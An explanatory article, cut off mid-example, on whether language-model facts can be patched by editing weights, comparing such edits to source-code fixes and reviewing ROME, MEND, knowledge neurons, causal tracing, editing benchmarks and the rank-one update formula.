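# Can Facts in a Language Model Be Patched by Editing Its Weights?

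## What is a weight edit, and what would make it like a source-code patch?

A weight edit is a direct, computed change to some of the numbers inside a trained language model. It aims to alter one fact or behaviour and leave the rest alone. The usual demonstration changes a well-known fact. For example, a GPT model continues "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) shows how to change the answer to "Paris" by editing a single matrix in the model. The new answer is deliberately false because the model is unlikely to have learned it from its training text, so if it appears, it can be attributed to the edit.

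A programmer can fix an ordinary program by changing its source code. Suppose a railway gives half fare to children under 12, but its booking program contains the line `if age <= 12: fare = fare / 2`, so twelve-year-olds pay too little. A programmer finds the line, deletes the equals sign and releases the change. Every twelve-year-old then pays full fare, on both the website and the ticket machine if both run that line, and nobody else's fare changes.

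Researchers have compared weight edits to software patches since the field began. Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Editable Neural Networks*, asked how to "patch a mistake" on one input without affecting a network's behavior on others. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, listed "issuing patches" among the main difficulties of maintaining a large model after release. How far the comparison holds depends on what in a model corresponds to the line of code a programmer would change.

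### What there is to change

GPT-style models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a probability for every token that might come next. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors up through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL, the model in many of the early editing experiments. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state. Each layer adds two contributions to it:

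$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$. The term $a$ comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The term $m$ comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which processes each token position separately. An MLP layer multiplies its input by a first matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Editing papers treat the second matrix as a kind of memory, so they call the vector that enters it a key and the vector that comes out a value. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the last token's hidden state after the final layer.

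The entries of all these matrices are the model's weights. GPT-2 XL has about 1.5 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed afterwards unless somebody changes them.

For editing purposes, a fact has three parts: a subject (Space Needle), a relation (is located in) and an object (Seattle). The prompt supplies the subject and relation, and the model supplies the object. An edit aims to make the model supply a different object for the same subject and relation. A database would store this triple in a row that anyone could look up and overwrite, but a transformer has no such row. *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (Zhu, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) describes each fact as spread over many weights, each of which can affect many facts.

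Retraining on corrected text takes too much computation for a handful of facts, and someone would first have to find every sentence in the training data that bears on them. Fine-tuning, a little further training on the corrections alone, takes far less but damages the model's other knowledge. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned single layers of BERT-Base, a small transformer from 2018, on 32 changed facts. The model learned 66 to 75% of them, but its accuracy on the other facts in the benchmark fell from 28.85% to below 1%. Limiting how far any weight could move raised that accuracy to about 18%. Sinitsin and colleagues had already tried preparing a network during training so that later corrections would do less harm. The editing methods of 2021 left the original training unchanged. In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) trained a second network to turn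 one correction into a weight change, and used it to teach a question-answering model that the capital of Namibia is Windhoek (the model had answered "Namibia"). Mitchell and colleagues made the idea work on models with more than 10 billion parameters. Locate-and-edit methods, such as Meng and colleagues' ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), need no second network. They pick a layer and a token where the model seems to recall the fact, and compute the weight change there.

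### What a code patch offers

A programmer can find the lines to change by reading the error message and the code. Cloudflare (2025), which carries web traffic for other sites, published its servers' error message and the three faulty lines of code in its account of an outage on 5 December 2025. The message gave a file name and a line number, 314. Someone who has never seen the rest of the program can follow the mistake, which is that the code looks up a result inside an object that does not exist if the system has skipped the relevant rule.

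Once the line is corrected, it is correct for every input that reaches it and for any other part of the program that calls it. Projects run automated tests on a proposed change before they accept it. Version-control tools combine changes from several people and flag conflicts. A bad change can also be undone, as when Cloudflare began its rollback at 09:11 and all traffic was flowing by 09:12.

*Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, criticizes the practice of releasing pretrained models and then never updating them. It proposes a "patch release" that would change a small subset of a model's parameters and guarantee no significant loss on the tasks the model supports. That guarantee is hard to give because a model has no specification to be checked against, only uses for which it is or is not acceptable, so people have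 to agree on what to test. Tracking and merging changes is easier. *Git-Theta* (2023), for instance, extends the version-control program Git to model parameters, with automatic merging and a record of what differs between versions. Such a tool can store two weight changes and add them together, but the resulting model may still answer questions badly.

Real patches also fall well short of the railway example. Regressions, in which a change breaks a feature that used to work, are common. Su, Pradel and Chen (2026), in *RippleGUItester*, examined 97,347 changes merged into the Firefox browser between May 2019 and January 2025. Of these, 11,910, or 12.2%, introduced new bugs despite code review and testing. The true share is probably higher, because some bugs go unnoticed and others are never linked to the change that caused them. One repair corrected the address that Firefox showed for its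 Passwords page, but made the page open inside a pop-up window if the user started from one. In an older study of large operating systems, *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues judged at least 14.8 to 24.4% of sampled fixes for released software to be incorrect. Some patches miss part of the problem, and others cause a new one. For example, a security fix described in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026) rejected most valid device names and introduced a new way to crash the system. Cloudflare's outage began with changes made while the company was shielding customers from a vulnerability in someone else's software. It lasted 25 minutes and hit customers who account for about 28% of the company's web traffic.

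So a weight edit should not be judged worse than a source-code patch merely because it sometimes breaks something. But the two fields' error rates can't be compared directly, because the Firefox figure counts changes that broke at least one thing, while editing papers count the share of test questions whose answers went wrong. An editor that preserved 99% of unrelated answers would look excellent by the editing papers' measure. It would fail almost every time by the Firefox measure, since a language model can answer far more than a hundred unrelated questions.

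With that caution, the virtues of a code patch translate into demands on a weight edit:

- Someone can work out where the model keeps the fact, and knowing the place helps to change it.
- The new answer appears however the user puts the question.
- Answers to other questions stay as they were.
- Facts that follow from the edited one change with it. If the Space Needle is in Paris, it is also in France. The literature calls these consequences ripple effects.
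- The model goes on treating the new fact as true when a user questions it or asks it to reason from it.
- A thousand edits work about as well as one, without a collapse of the model's general abilities.
- Edits made separately, or alongside other kinds of training, still work once somebody combines them.
- Someone other than the editor can check the change before release, and undo it afterwards.

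### How researchers score an edit

Most editing papers measure only a few of these. Efficacy is how often the edited model gives the new answer to the exact prompt used for the edit. Generalization is how often it gives the new answer to a paraphrase of that prompt. Specificity is how well the edit preserves its answers to unrelated questions. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes these three as the field's traditional tests and says benchmarks for logical consequences came later.

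The names vary. Mitchell and colleagues write reliability, generality and locality. De Cao and colleagues write success rate, equivalence accuracy and retain accuracy, and give a practical reason for caring about the last: a company may have tested a model's existing predictions at length, and an edit that shifts them throws that work away. In the notation of Hsueh, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Editing the Mind of Giants*, a survey of editing's side effects, $f_{\theta_e}$ is the edited model and each metric is an average of hits over a set of questions:

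$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbb{1}\{f_{\theta_e}(x)=y\}$$

For efficacy, the pairs $(x,y)$ are the edit prompts with their new answers. For generalization, they are rephrasings of those prompts with the same new answers. For specificity, they are unrelated prompts with the answers the model gave before the edit.

None of these numbers means much alone. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on one false fact at a time, for 2,000 facts. Efficacy was 100% and generalization 96.6%. But the new answer usually spread to questions about similar subjects, where the old and still correct answer remained the likelier one in only 10.3% of cases.

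Two benchmarks supply most of the questions. The older one, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), began as a question-answering dataset, and Zhu and colleagues were early to use it for editing. The version Meng and colleagues used has 10,000 records, each with a factual statement, one paraphrase and one unrelated fact. In one record, the question is what year the Panzer 58, a Swiss tank, was commissioned. The paraphrase is about its launch, and the unrelated question is when the Wave Hill walk-off, a strike in Australia, ended. The target answer, 1958, is true, as are all the answers in zsRE. An edit succeeds if the new answer is the model's top prediction.

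The unrelated questions in zsRE are a poor test for damage from an edit, because the damage tends to affect subjects closely related to the edited one, and randomly drawn questions are seldom about those. MEND, the editor of Mitchell and colleagues, barely changed GPT-2 XL's accuracy on these questions, from 24.2% to 24.1%, but reduced its accuracy on questions about neighbouring subjects in the other benchmark from 78.1% to 37.9%.

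That other benchmark is CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built for the purpose. Each of its 21,919 records specifies a false answer that the model normally rates as less likely than the true one before the edit. If the false answer were already likely, the edit would be easy and the benchmark would overstate how well the editing method works. One record changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. It contains the edit prompt, two paraphrase prompts and ten neighbourhood prompts. The neighbourhood prompts are about other subjects that share the old answer, in this case organisations with headquarters in Ankara, and the edit should not change the model's answers to them.

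| Prompts in the record | Example | Counts as a success if |
|---|---|---|
| 1 edit prompt | The headquarters of Gazi University is in | Glasgow is likelier than Ankara |
| 2 paraphrase prompts | Gazi University is headquartered in | Glasgow is likelier than Ankara |
| 10 neighbourhood prompts | Turkish Historical Society is headquartered in | Ankara is likelier than Glasgow |

Almost every result on CounterFact has to be read with the rule in the right-hand column in mind, which compares two answers and ignores all the others. Suppose an edited model gives Glasgow a probability of 3%, Ankara 2% and Istanbul 40%. The edit passes, although the model would most likely write "Istanbul". Unedited GPT-2 XL already passes on 22.2% of the edit prompts, because it gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one. Meng and colleagues also report the average gap between the two probabilities,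 which gives some idea of how decisive an edit was, but the headline scores are the pass rates.

Both benchmarks are still in use, sometimes with stricter scoring. *ALOE* (2026), which edits models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, counts an edit only if the model's output matches the target exactly, for both the original prompt and rephrasings. A score of 95% under that rule is a much stronger result than 95% under CounterFact's original rule, but both are reported as "efficacy".

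## Where does a language model store a fact, and does knowing that help to change it?

In the railway's booking program, finding the faulty line is almost the same job as fixing it, but a programmer could correct the fare without finding the line. For example, they could add a rule to the payment page that doubles the fare for twelve-year-olds. Those passengers would then pay the right amount, although the mistake, `if age <= 12`, would still be in the program.

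The same can happen in a language model, so the question of where a fact is covers three separate claims:

- *The model recalls the fact here.* As the model processes a question, the information appears at this token and layer or passes through it. Researchers test this by interfering with hidden states while the model runs.
- *The model stores the fact here.* These particular weights hold the information, and the model would lose it without them.
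- *An editor can change the fact here.* Altering these weights produces a new answer.

The evidence for the first claim is good. The evidence for the second is loose, because it identifies broad regions of a model, and nobody has found a set of weights that holds only one fact. Evidence for the third is so plentiful, and comes from so many places in the model, that it does little to help us judge the other two.

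### MLP layers as memories

The idea that facts are in the MLP layers grew out of a paper that was mostly not about facts. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wanted to know what MLP layers do at all, given that they hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. ("Feed-forward layer" is another name for an MLP layer.) Leaving out constant terms, such a layer computes

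$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(x K^{\top})\,V$$

where $x$ is the input vector, $K$ is the first matrix, $V$ is the second and $f$ is the simple nonlinear function between them. Multiplying $x$ by one row of $K$ gives a single number, which is large when the input resembles that row. After passing through $f$, this number is the activation of one neuron. The layer then takes the matching row of $V$, scales it by the activation and adds it to the output. Each neuron therefore pairs a pattern to detect with a vector to write. Geva and colleagues call the two rows a key and a value, so their keys and values belong to single neurons and not, as in editing papers, to the whole layer.

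The experiment used a model with 16 layers of 4,096 neurons each, trained on Wikipedia text. The researchers sampled ten neurons per layer, collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Most patterns in the lower layers were shallow, such as text ending in the word "substitutes", while most in the upper layers concerned meaning, such as text about television shows.

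The researchers converted each neuron's row of $V$ into a ranking of possible next words to see what the neuron writes. They then checked whether the top-ranked word matched the actual next word in the text that activated the neuron most. It almost never did in the lower ten layers. The match rate rose to 3.5% in the upper layers, which is low but well above the roughly 0.0004% expected by chance.

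These results are evidence against the idea that each neuron stores one fact. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction was a word that no neuron in the layer ranked first, so the prediction came from the neurons' combined output. The neurons also responded to patterns like "ends with a time range" rather than facts like "the Space Needle is in Seattle". Later work has supported the claim that people can read such patterns, though finding a readable pattern is not the same as finding a stored fact. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found these neurons almost as easy to interpret as the features that researchers get from sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to pull readable features out of a model's activations.

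### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, went looking for facts directly. They gave BERT-Base sentences with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is __", and scored every MLP neuron by its contribution to the right answer. The score comes from setting the neuron's activation to zero, raising it in steps to its normal level $\bar w$, and adding up how strongly the probability $P$ of the right answer responds along the way:

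$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = \bar w \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w)}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

A neuron can score highly because it responds to a word in the prompt, regardless of the fact. To filter out such neurons, Dai and colleagues phrased each fact in several ways, using an average of nearly nine templates per relation. They kept only neurons that scored at least a fifth of the maximum in most of the phrasings. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers.

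That number is not very surprising, because the researchers adjusted the filter for each relation until the average fell between two and five. The small overlap between the neurons for different facts is more informative. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, and two facts with different relations shared 0.09. The neurons also responded more strongly to sentences that state the fact. Those for Ireland's capital were much more active on web sentences that call Dublin the capital than on sentences that merely mention Dublin and Ireland.

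Setting the activations of a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. These are large effects for about four neurons out of nearly 37,000. The same changes to neurons chosen only for being highly active moved the probability by less than 2%. Most of the original probability remained when the fact's neurons were set to zero, so they contribute to the answer but do not account for all of it.

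Dai and colleagues also tried to edit facts. They took the second-matrix rows belonging to a fact's neurons, subtracted the vector for the old answer, and added eight times the vector for a new one. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases. The same change to randomly chosen neurons never worked.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, tested whether this search also finds neurons for grammar, which nobody would call a fact. They focused on the rule that makes "those horses" correct English and "that horses" incorrect. They used 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ only in this respect, and ran the neuron search on BERT for 283 combinations of determiner and noun.

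The search repeatedly found the same two neurons. One appeared in 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% of those with "that". The other appeared in every combination with "these" or "those". Neither appeared with determiners of the opposite number. When Niu and colleagues set the plural neuron to zero, the model also became less likely to use other plural words, including "two", "both" and "several", which the search had not used. By Dai and colleagues' standard, then, BERT stores grammatical number in two neurons, just as it stores the capital of Ireland in a few.

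Niu and colleagues doubted that this was knowledge of either kind, for two reasons. First, silencing the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely. That word is grammatical with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but occurs more often with plurals, so the neuron's effect seems to reflect which words usually appear together, and the grammatical rule only roughly. Second, silencing neurons rarely changed the model's choice. BERT preferred the correct determiner in 100% of the test sentences beforehand and 94.8% afterwards, the largest drop in the four sets of sentences they report. For facts, they cite an evaluation in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark.

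Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns", meaning regularities in how words go together. Someone who wants to patch a model could ignore the part of this dispute that is about the word "knowledge", but if the weights hold patterns of wording, an edit may work for one wording and miss another that means the same. In their example, GPT-2 XL was edited with ROME to say that someone with a toothache should see a lawyer, but it still recommended a dentist when asked about "tooth pain".

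Their grammatical test of ROME is less informative. They edited the model to follow "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is" instead of "are", and the change did not carry over to "The pilots near the taxi drivers". ROME's designers wanted each edit to affect only one subject, so this result was expected. It does confirm that the edit changed how the model treats a phrase without changing the grammatical rule.

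### Causal tracing

Knowledge-neuron scores apply to single neurons at the token where the model fills in the answer. Meng and colleagues looked more broadly for the token and layer where the information that decides the answer first appears. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model on the same prompt three times.

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers record every hidden state.
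2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens before the first layer. The noise is about three times the normal spread of such vectors, enough to hide which building the prompt is about. The probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again. At one token and one layer, however, they overwrite the hidden state with the one recorded in the clean run, and let the rest of the computation continue from there.

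If the third run brings "Seattle" back, that single hidden state carried enough information to make up for the hidden subject. Repeating the run for every token and layer gives a map of the prompt. In symbols, with $o$ for the correct answer and an asterisk for the corrupted run, the total effect of the noise and the indirect effect of one hidden state are

$$\mathrm{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o], \qquad \mathrm{IE} = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

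In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), noise lowers the model's probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one hidden state recovered as much as 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. The largest recovery came from layer 15 of 48, at the last token of the subject (for "Space Needle", the fragment "le"). The effect at this early site was the new finding. Hidden states at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had strong effects, as expected, because the model is about to produce its answer there.

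They then restored only what the MLP layers had contributed, or only what attention had. At the last subject token, MLP contributions recovered up to 6.6 points and attention 1.6. They also restored a hidden state while holding the MLP contributions at that token to their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers then lost its effect, which suggests that the MLP layers above them turn a name into information about the thing named. Holding attention to its corrupted values caused no such loss.

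From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the model take in a subject's name and output what the model has memorized about it, and that attention in higher layers then copies this information to the last token. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact.

Causal tracing overwrites hidden states but leaves the weights unchanged, so it gives direct evidence about where recall happens and only indirect evidence about storage. Hase and colleagues explain that researchers tracing MLP contributions usually restore several neighbouring layers together, often five or ten, so a peak marks a range of layers rather than a single layer. Averages also hide differences between examples. Niu and colleagues found that many individual facts do not show the clean split between an early MLP site and a late attention site, and neither do grammatical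 examples.

The layers that tracing identifies also differ between model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, ran tracing on 17 models, testing each on 100 facts it already completed correctly. GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B showed the familiar peak in the early MLP layers. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B and DeepSeek's version of a Qwen model of the same size, the effect peaked in the early attention layers and was concentrated in the fourth.

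In a second test, Choe and colleagues held parts of the model to their corrupted values, as Meng and colleagues had done. In the GPT and Llama models, doing this to the early MLP layers removed much of the effect. In the Qwen models, doing it to the early attention layers hardly mattered, even though the restoration test had singled out those layers. Choe and colleagues think the second test fails to suppress attention fully. When they set each component's contribution to zero over five neighbouring layers, attention again mattered more than the MLP layers in the Qwen models. Their explanation may be right, but two versions of the same technique gave opposite results for the same models, and it took a third to decide between them. The tracing evidence for always editing an MLP layer is weaker in Qwen models than in GPT-2 XL.

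The position in the text seems to hold up best. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) traced 400 facts in Mamba-2.8b, a language model with neither attention nor separate MLP layers. They replaced the subject with a different one (Pelé for Michael Jordan, for example) instead of adding noise, because noise can push a model into states that never occur in ordinary use. The early site still appeared at the last token of the subject, in the early to middle layers.

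### From the subject to the answer

Causal tracing does not show how the answer gets from the subject to the end of the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied this process in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, using about 1,200 facts each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and found three steps.

First, the model builds a description of the subject at the subject's last token. To measure this, the researchers converted the hidden state there into a ranking of words and checked what share of the top 50 appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Cancelling the contributions of ten early MLP layers cut it by about 88%, while cancelling attention cut it by less than 30%.

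Next, information about the relation reaches the last token of the prompt. Finally, attention at that token picks the relevant attribute out of the description. When the researchers stopped the last token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the rest of the prompt lowered the probability by 35 to 45%. This effect occurred at earlier layers, which is how they know that the relation arrives first.

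The last step selects the answer from many candidates. In the description of the subject, the right answer ranked about 1,000th on average, out of some 50,000 possible tokens. Yet for 68.2% of the facts, attention in at least one layer contributed a vector whose top word was the model's eventual answer. The MLP layers did this for 31.3%.

Some attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) also seem to store facts. Among cases in which attention extracted the answer, some head's weights linked a token of the subject to that answer 30.2% of the time in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. ROME changes only one MLP matrix, so if an attention head also links Space Needle to Seattle, the edit leaves that link in place and has to outweigh it.

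Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that models recall facts by adding up the contributions of several independent mechanisms. On prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", each mechanism pushes the model towards a set of possible answers, and the right answer gets the largest combined push. If so, no single place in the model holds the fact.

In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind tried to trace one narrow kind of fact, the sport an athlete plays, to individual neurons. They used Pythia 2.8B, an open model, and 1,500 athletes from baseball, basketball and American football. They succeeded in simplifying the model. The first two attention layers combine the first name and surname at the surname, since "Jordan" alone doesn't identify an athlete. Five MLP layers then turn the combined name into a vector from which a simple linear test can read the sport.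 Run on their own, those five layers got the sport right for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

Attempts to explain what happened inside the five layers had little success. One hypothesis was that single neurons recognize a full name and write the sport directly, but the neurons that wrote the sport depended on the output of earlier ones. Another was that the first few layers turn each name into an arbitrary code, which the later layers look up. If so, the sport should have been unreadable halfway through, but it became steadily easier to read from one layer to the next.

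The team gave up after six or seven person-months and advised others to treat these layers as a lookup table with no readable parts. Their explanation is that such facts follow no pattern, since nothing about the name Tim Duncan suggests basketball. Without a pattern to exploit, training doesn't favour arranging the facts in a way that people can follow, and it probably packs many of them into the same neurons. The team could not rule out a readable arrangement, because they had only 1,500 facts to explain the behaviour of some 50,000 neurons.

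In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) construct MLP layers that store a chosen set of facts, which shows that an MLP layer can store facts. They consider it still unclear how trained language models do so. Nobody can yet look at the weights that make a model answer "basketball" and see what they do, as a programmer could with Cloudflare's three faulty lines.

### Does tracing show where to edit?

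An editing method might not need to read the weights if we knew which ones to change. Meng and colleagues used their averaged tracing results to choose a layer for ROME, which edits layer 6 of 28 by default in GPT-J. But when Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, the tracing effect for many of them peaked outside the range that editing methods usually change, layers 4 to 9. Some peaked in layers 1 to 3, for example, and others in layers 16 to 20. If tracing finds where a fact is, editing each fact near its own peak should work better.

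Hase and colleagues tested this by editing each fact with ROME at nine different layers. They scored an edit by how far it raised the probability of the new, false answer, as a fraction of the largest possible rise:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

At layer 6, edits worked slightly *worse* for facts with stronger tracing effects there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. They then measured how much of the variation in edit success each factor explained.

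| Factor | Variation in ROME's success explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer was edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both together | 94.8% |

Once the layer is known, tracing adds 0.1 percentage points.

The table needs careful reading because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Nearly all edits succeeded, which left little variation for tracing to predict. Most of the 94.7% presumably reflects failures at the last layer. Those failures occur because a transformer has no attention after its last layer to carry a change from the subject to the end of the prompt.

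But the result does not depend on ROME's high scores. Hase and colleagues repeated the test with MEMIT, a related method that spreads an edit over several layers, and with fine-tuning of one layer or five. Across all the methods and tasks, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Tracing explained at most another 3.2 percentage points, although much of the variation was left to explain. They got similar results when they scored paraphrases and neighbouring subjects, used GPT-2 XL, or took their facts from zsRE.

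Tracing may not match what an editor needs, because it looks for information that supports the *true* answer when the subject is noisy, while an edit installs a *false* answer for a normal subject. So Hase and colleagues tested edits that were more like tracing. Starting from "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", they tried to erase the answer "Spain", to strengthen it, and to force the model to give it even with noise on the subject. When they used fine-tuning, only the last, which copies the set-up of tracing, showed a clear relationship between tracing results and editing success, and tracing explained just 3% more of the variation in that success. Knowing where a fact was stored did not help to erase it, which is perhaps the most surprising result.

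They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information built up in others: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They admit that this is odd, because swapping a transformer's layers around usually does great damage, so it should matter where information enters.

This counts against Meng and colleagues' use of tracing more than against their theory. They had conjectured that any middle layer could hold any fact, and successful edits across many layers fit that well. Tracing did help editors choose which token to target. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that ROME works better on average when it targets the last token of the subject than when it targets another token.

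The Mamba experiments suggest that tracing can show roughly the depth at which it becomes too late to edit at the subject, but not which of the workable places before that is best. Sen Sharma and colleagues applied ROME to the first 2,000 CounterFact records and got high scores by changing any one of three matrices, over a range of early to middle layers. Beyond about layer 43, edits to two of the matrices generalized worse. Tracing shows the subject's last token losing its influence at around the same depth.

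All this undermines the common practice of arguing for a location by showing that an edit there works. Dai and colleagues supported their knowledge neurons partly in this way, and Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a test of their theory. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows how badly this argument can fail, using the example of truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. Earlier work had picked out the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to the output of those heads made the model more truthful, and doing the same to 16 random heads worked much less well. This appears to be strong evidence that the 16 heads are special.

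Wang and Veitch then replaced the fixed vector with the best change they could find by training. Changing the chosen heads this way made the model about as truthful as training all the heads together, but changing random heads often worked just as well. They then tried 24 single heads picked at random and found five that were each enough alone, though none of the five had looked promising in the original search.

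The experiment concerns a general tendency and attention heads, whereas ROME changes single facts through MLP layers. But the faulty inference is the same, and a successful edit should be compared with equally careful edits elsewhere. Dai and colleagues made this sort of comparison with random neurons, although they applied the same fixed recipe to every neuron and did not look for the best edit at each place. Wang and Veitch's random heads had also looked useless until somebody searched for the best change to make there.

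An edit can therefore work without locating the original fact. ROME and similar methods target the last token of the subject, use a default layer for each model, and compute a change strong enough to produce the new answer. If Hase and colleagues are right that such edits override the old fact, it may still be in the weights, where a question that takes another route through the model could reach it.

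## How does a locate-and-edit method change the weights?

ROME changes $W$, the second matrix of a single MLP layer. In GPT-2 XL, it edits layer 18 (counting from zero), where $W$ has 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns, or about 10 million weights. $W$ turns a key $k$ of 6,400 numbers into a value $Wk$ of 1,600 numbers.

To make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME uses a key that represents the Space Needle and a value that leads the model to answer "Paris". It then changes $W$ so that this key returns this value, while changing the output for other keys as little as possible.

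### ROME: one fact, one matrix

To get the key $k_*$, Meng and colleagues run the model on text that ends with the subject and record the vector that enters $W$ at the subject's last token. The words before the subject slightly affect this vector, so the researchers average it over 20 short random openings placed before the subject. Without the openings, ROME's overall score on CounterFact, which combines efficacy, generalization and specificity, fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

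GPT models process text from left to right, so at the last token of "Space Needle" the model has not yet processed "is located in". The key therefore identifies the subject but contains nothing about the relation. As a result, the new value must encode the new city along with everything else about the tower that the edit should preserve.

ROME finds this value $v_*$ by trial and improvement. It replaces the MLP layer's output at the subject's last token with a trial vector $z$, then adjusts $z$ by gradient descent for up to 20 steps to minimize

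$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z[\,o^* \mid x_j + p\,] \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z[\,\cdot \mid p'\,]\,\big\|\,P[\,\cdot \mid p'\,]\big)$$

$P_z$ is the model's output with the trial vector in place, and $P$ is its normal output. The first term is small when the model gives the new object $o^*$ ("Paris") a high probability after the edit prompt $p$, preceded by various openings $x_j$. The second term measures how far the predictions for a prompt $p'$ of the form "Space Needle is a" have moved from those of the unedited model. It discourages changes to what kind of thing the subject is, which Meng and colleagues call "essence drift", but does not always prevent them. After an edit that credited Microsoft with the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL generated text describing the game as "a standard for Microsoft Office".

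The search leaves the weights unchanged. It accepts any vector that makes the model produce the right word, so it doesn't look up anything the model has stored about Paris.

What remains is to insert the pair into $W$. Let the columns of a matrix $K$ be keys from ordinary text. A change $\Delta$ to $W$ alters the outputs for those keys by $\Delta K$, so ROME looks for the $\Delta$ that solves

$$\text{minimize } \|\Delta K\|^2 \quad\text{such that}\quad (W+\Delta)k_* = v_*$$

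where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Meng and colleagues reach this problem by assuming that training has made $W$ the best possible fit to some list of keys and values. Nobody has such a list to check. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, ask only that the present outputs stay as they are, which avoids the assumption and leads to the same formula.

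The standard method for a minimum under a constraint (Lagrange multipliers) gives $\Delta KK^{\top} = \Lambda k_*^{\top}$, where $\Lambda$ is a vector still to be found. Writing $C$ for $KK^{\top}$ and multiplying by its inverse gives $\Delta = \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$. The constraint then determines $\Lambda$:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

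The numerator is the gap between the target value and the value that $W$ returns now. The denominator is a single number that scales the change to close the gap exactly. $C$ is, up to scale, the covariance of the keys (without subtracting their mean), and it shows which directions are most common in ordinary text. Meng and colleagues estimate it once from 100,000 keys, sampled from every kind of token in Wikipedia. After that, an edit to GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds on one graphics processor.

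The change is a column of 1,600 numbers multiplied by a row of 6,400, which is why the method's name includes "rank-one". So 8,000 numbers describe the whole change, although it alters nearly all of the matrix's 10 million weights.

### Where the side effects go

For any other key $k$, the edit changes the matrix's output by $\Lambda$ multiplied by the number $(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k$. These changes therefore all lie along the same line and differ only in size and sign.

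An example with two-number keys shows what $C$ does. Suppose $W$ is the identity matrix, so each key returns itself. Ordinary text contains the key $(1,0)$ four times for every $(0,1)$, which makes $C = \mathrm{diag}(4,1)$. The edit should make $k_* = (1,1)$ return $v_* = (3,1)$. Then

$$C^{-1}k_* = (0.25,\,1), \qquad (C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_* = 1.25, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{(2,0)}{1.25} = (1.6,\,0)$$

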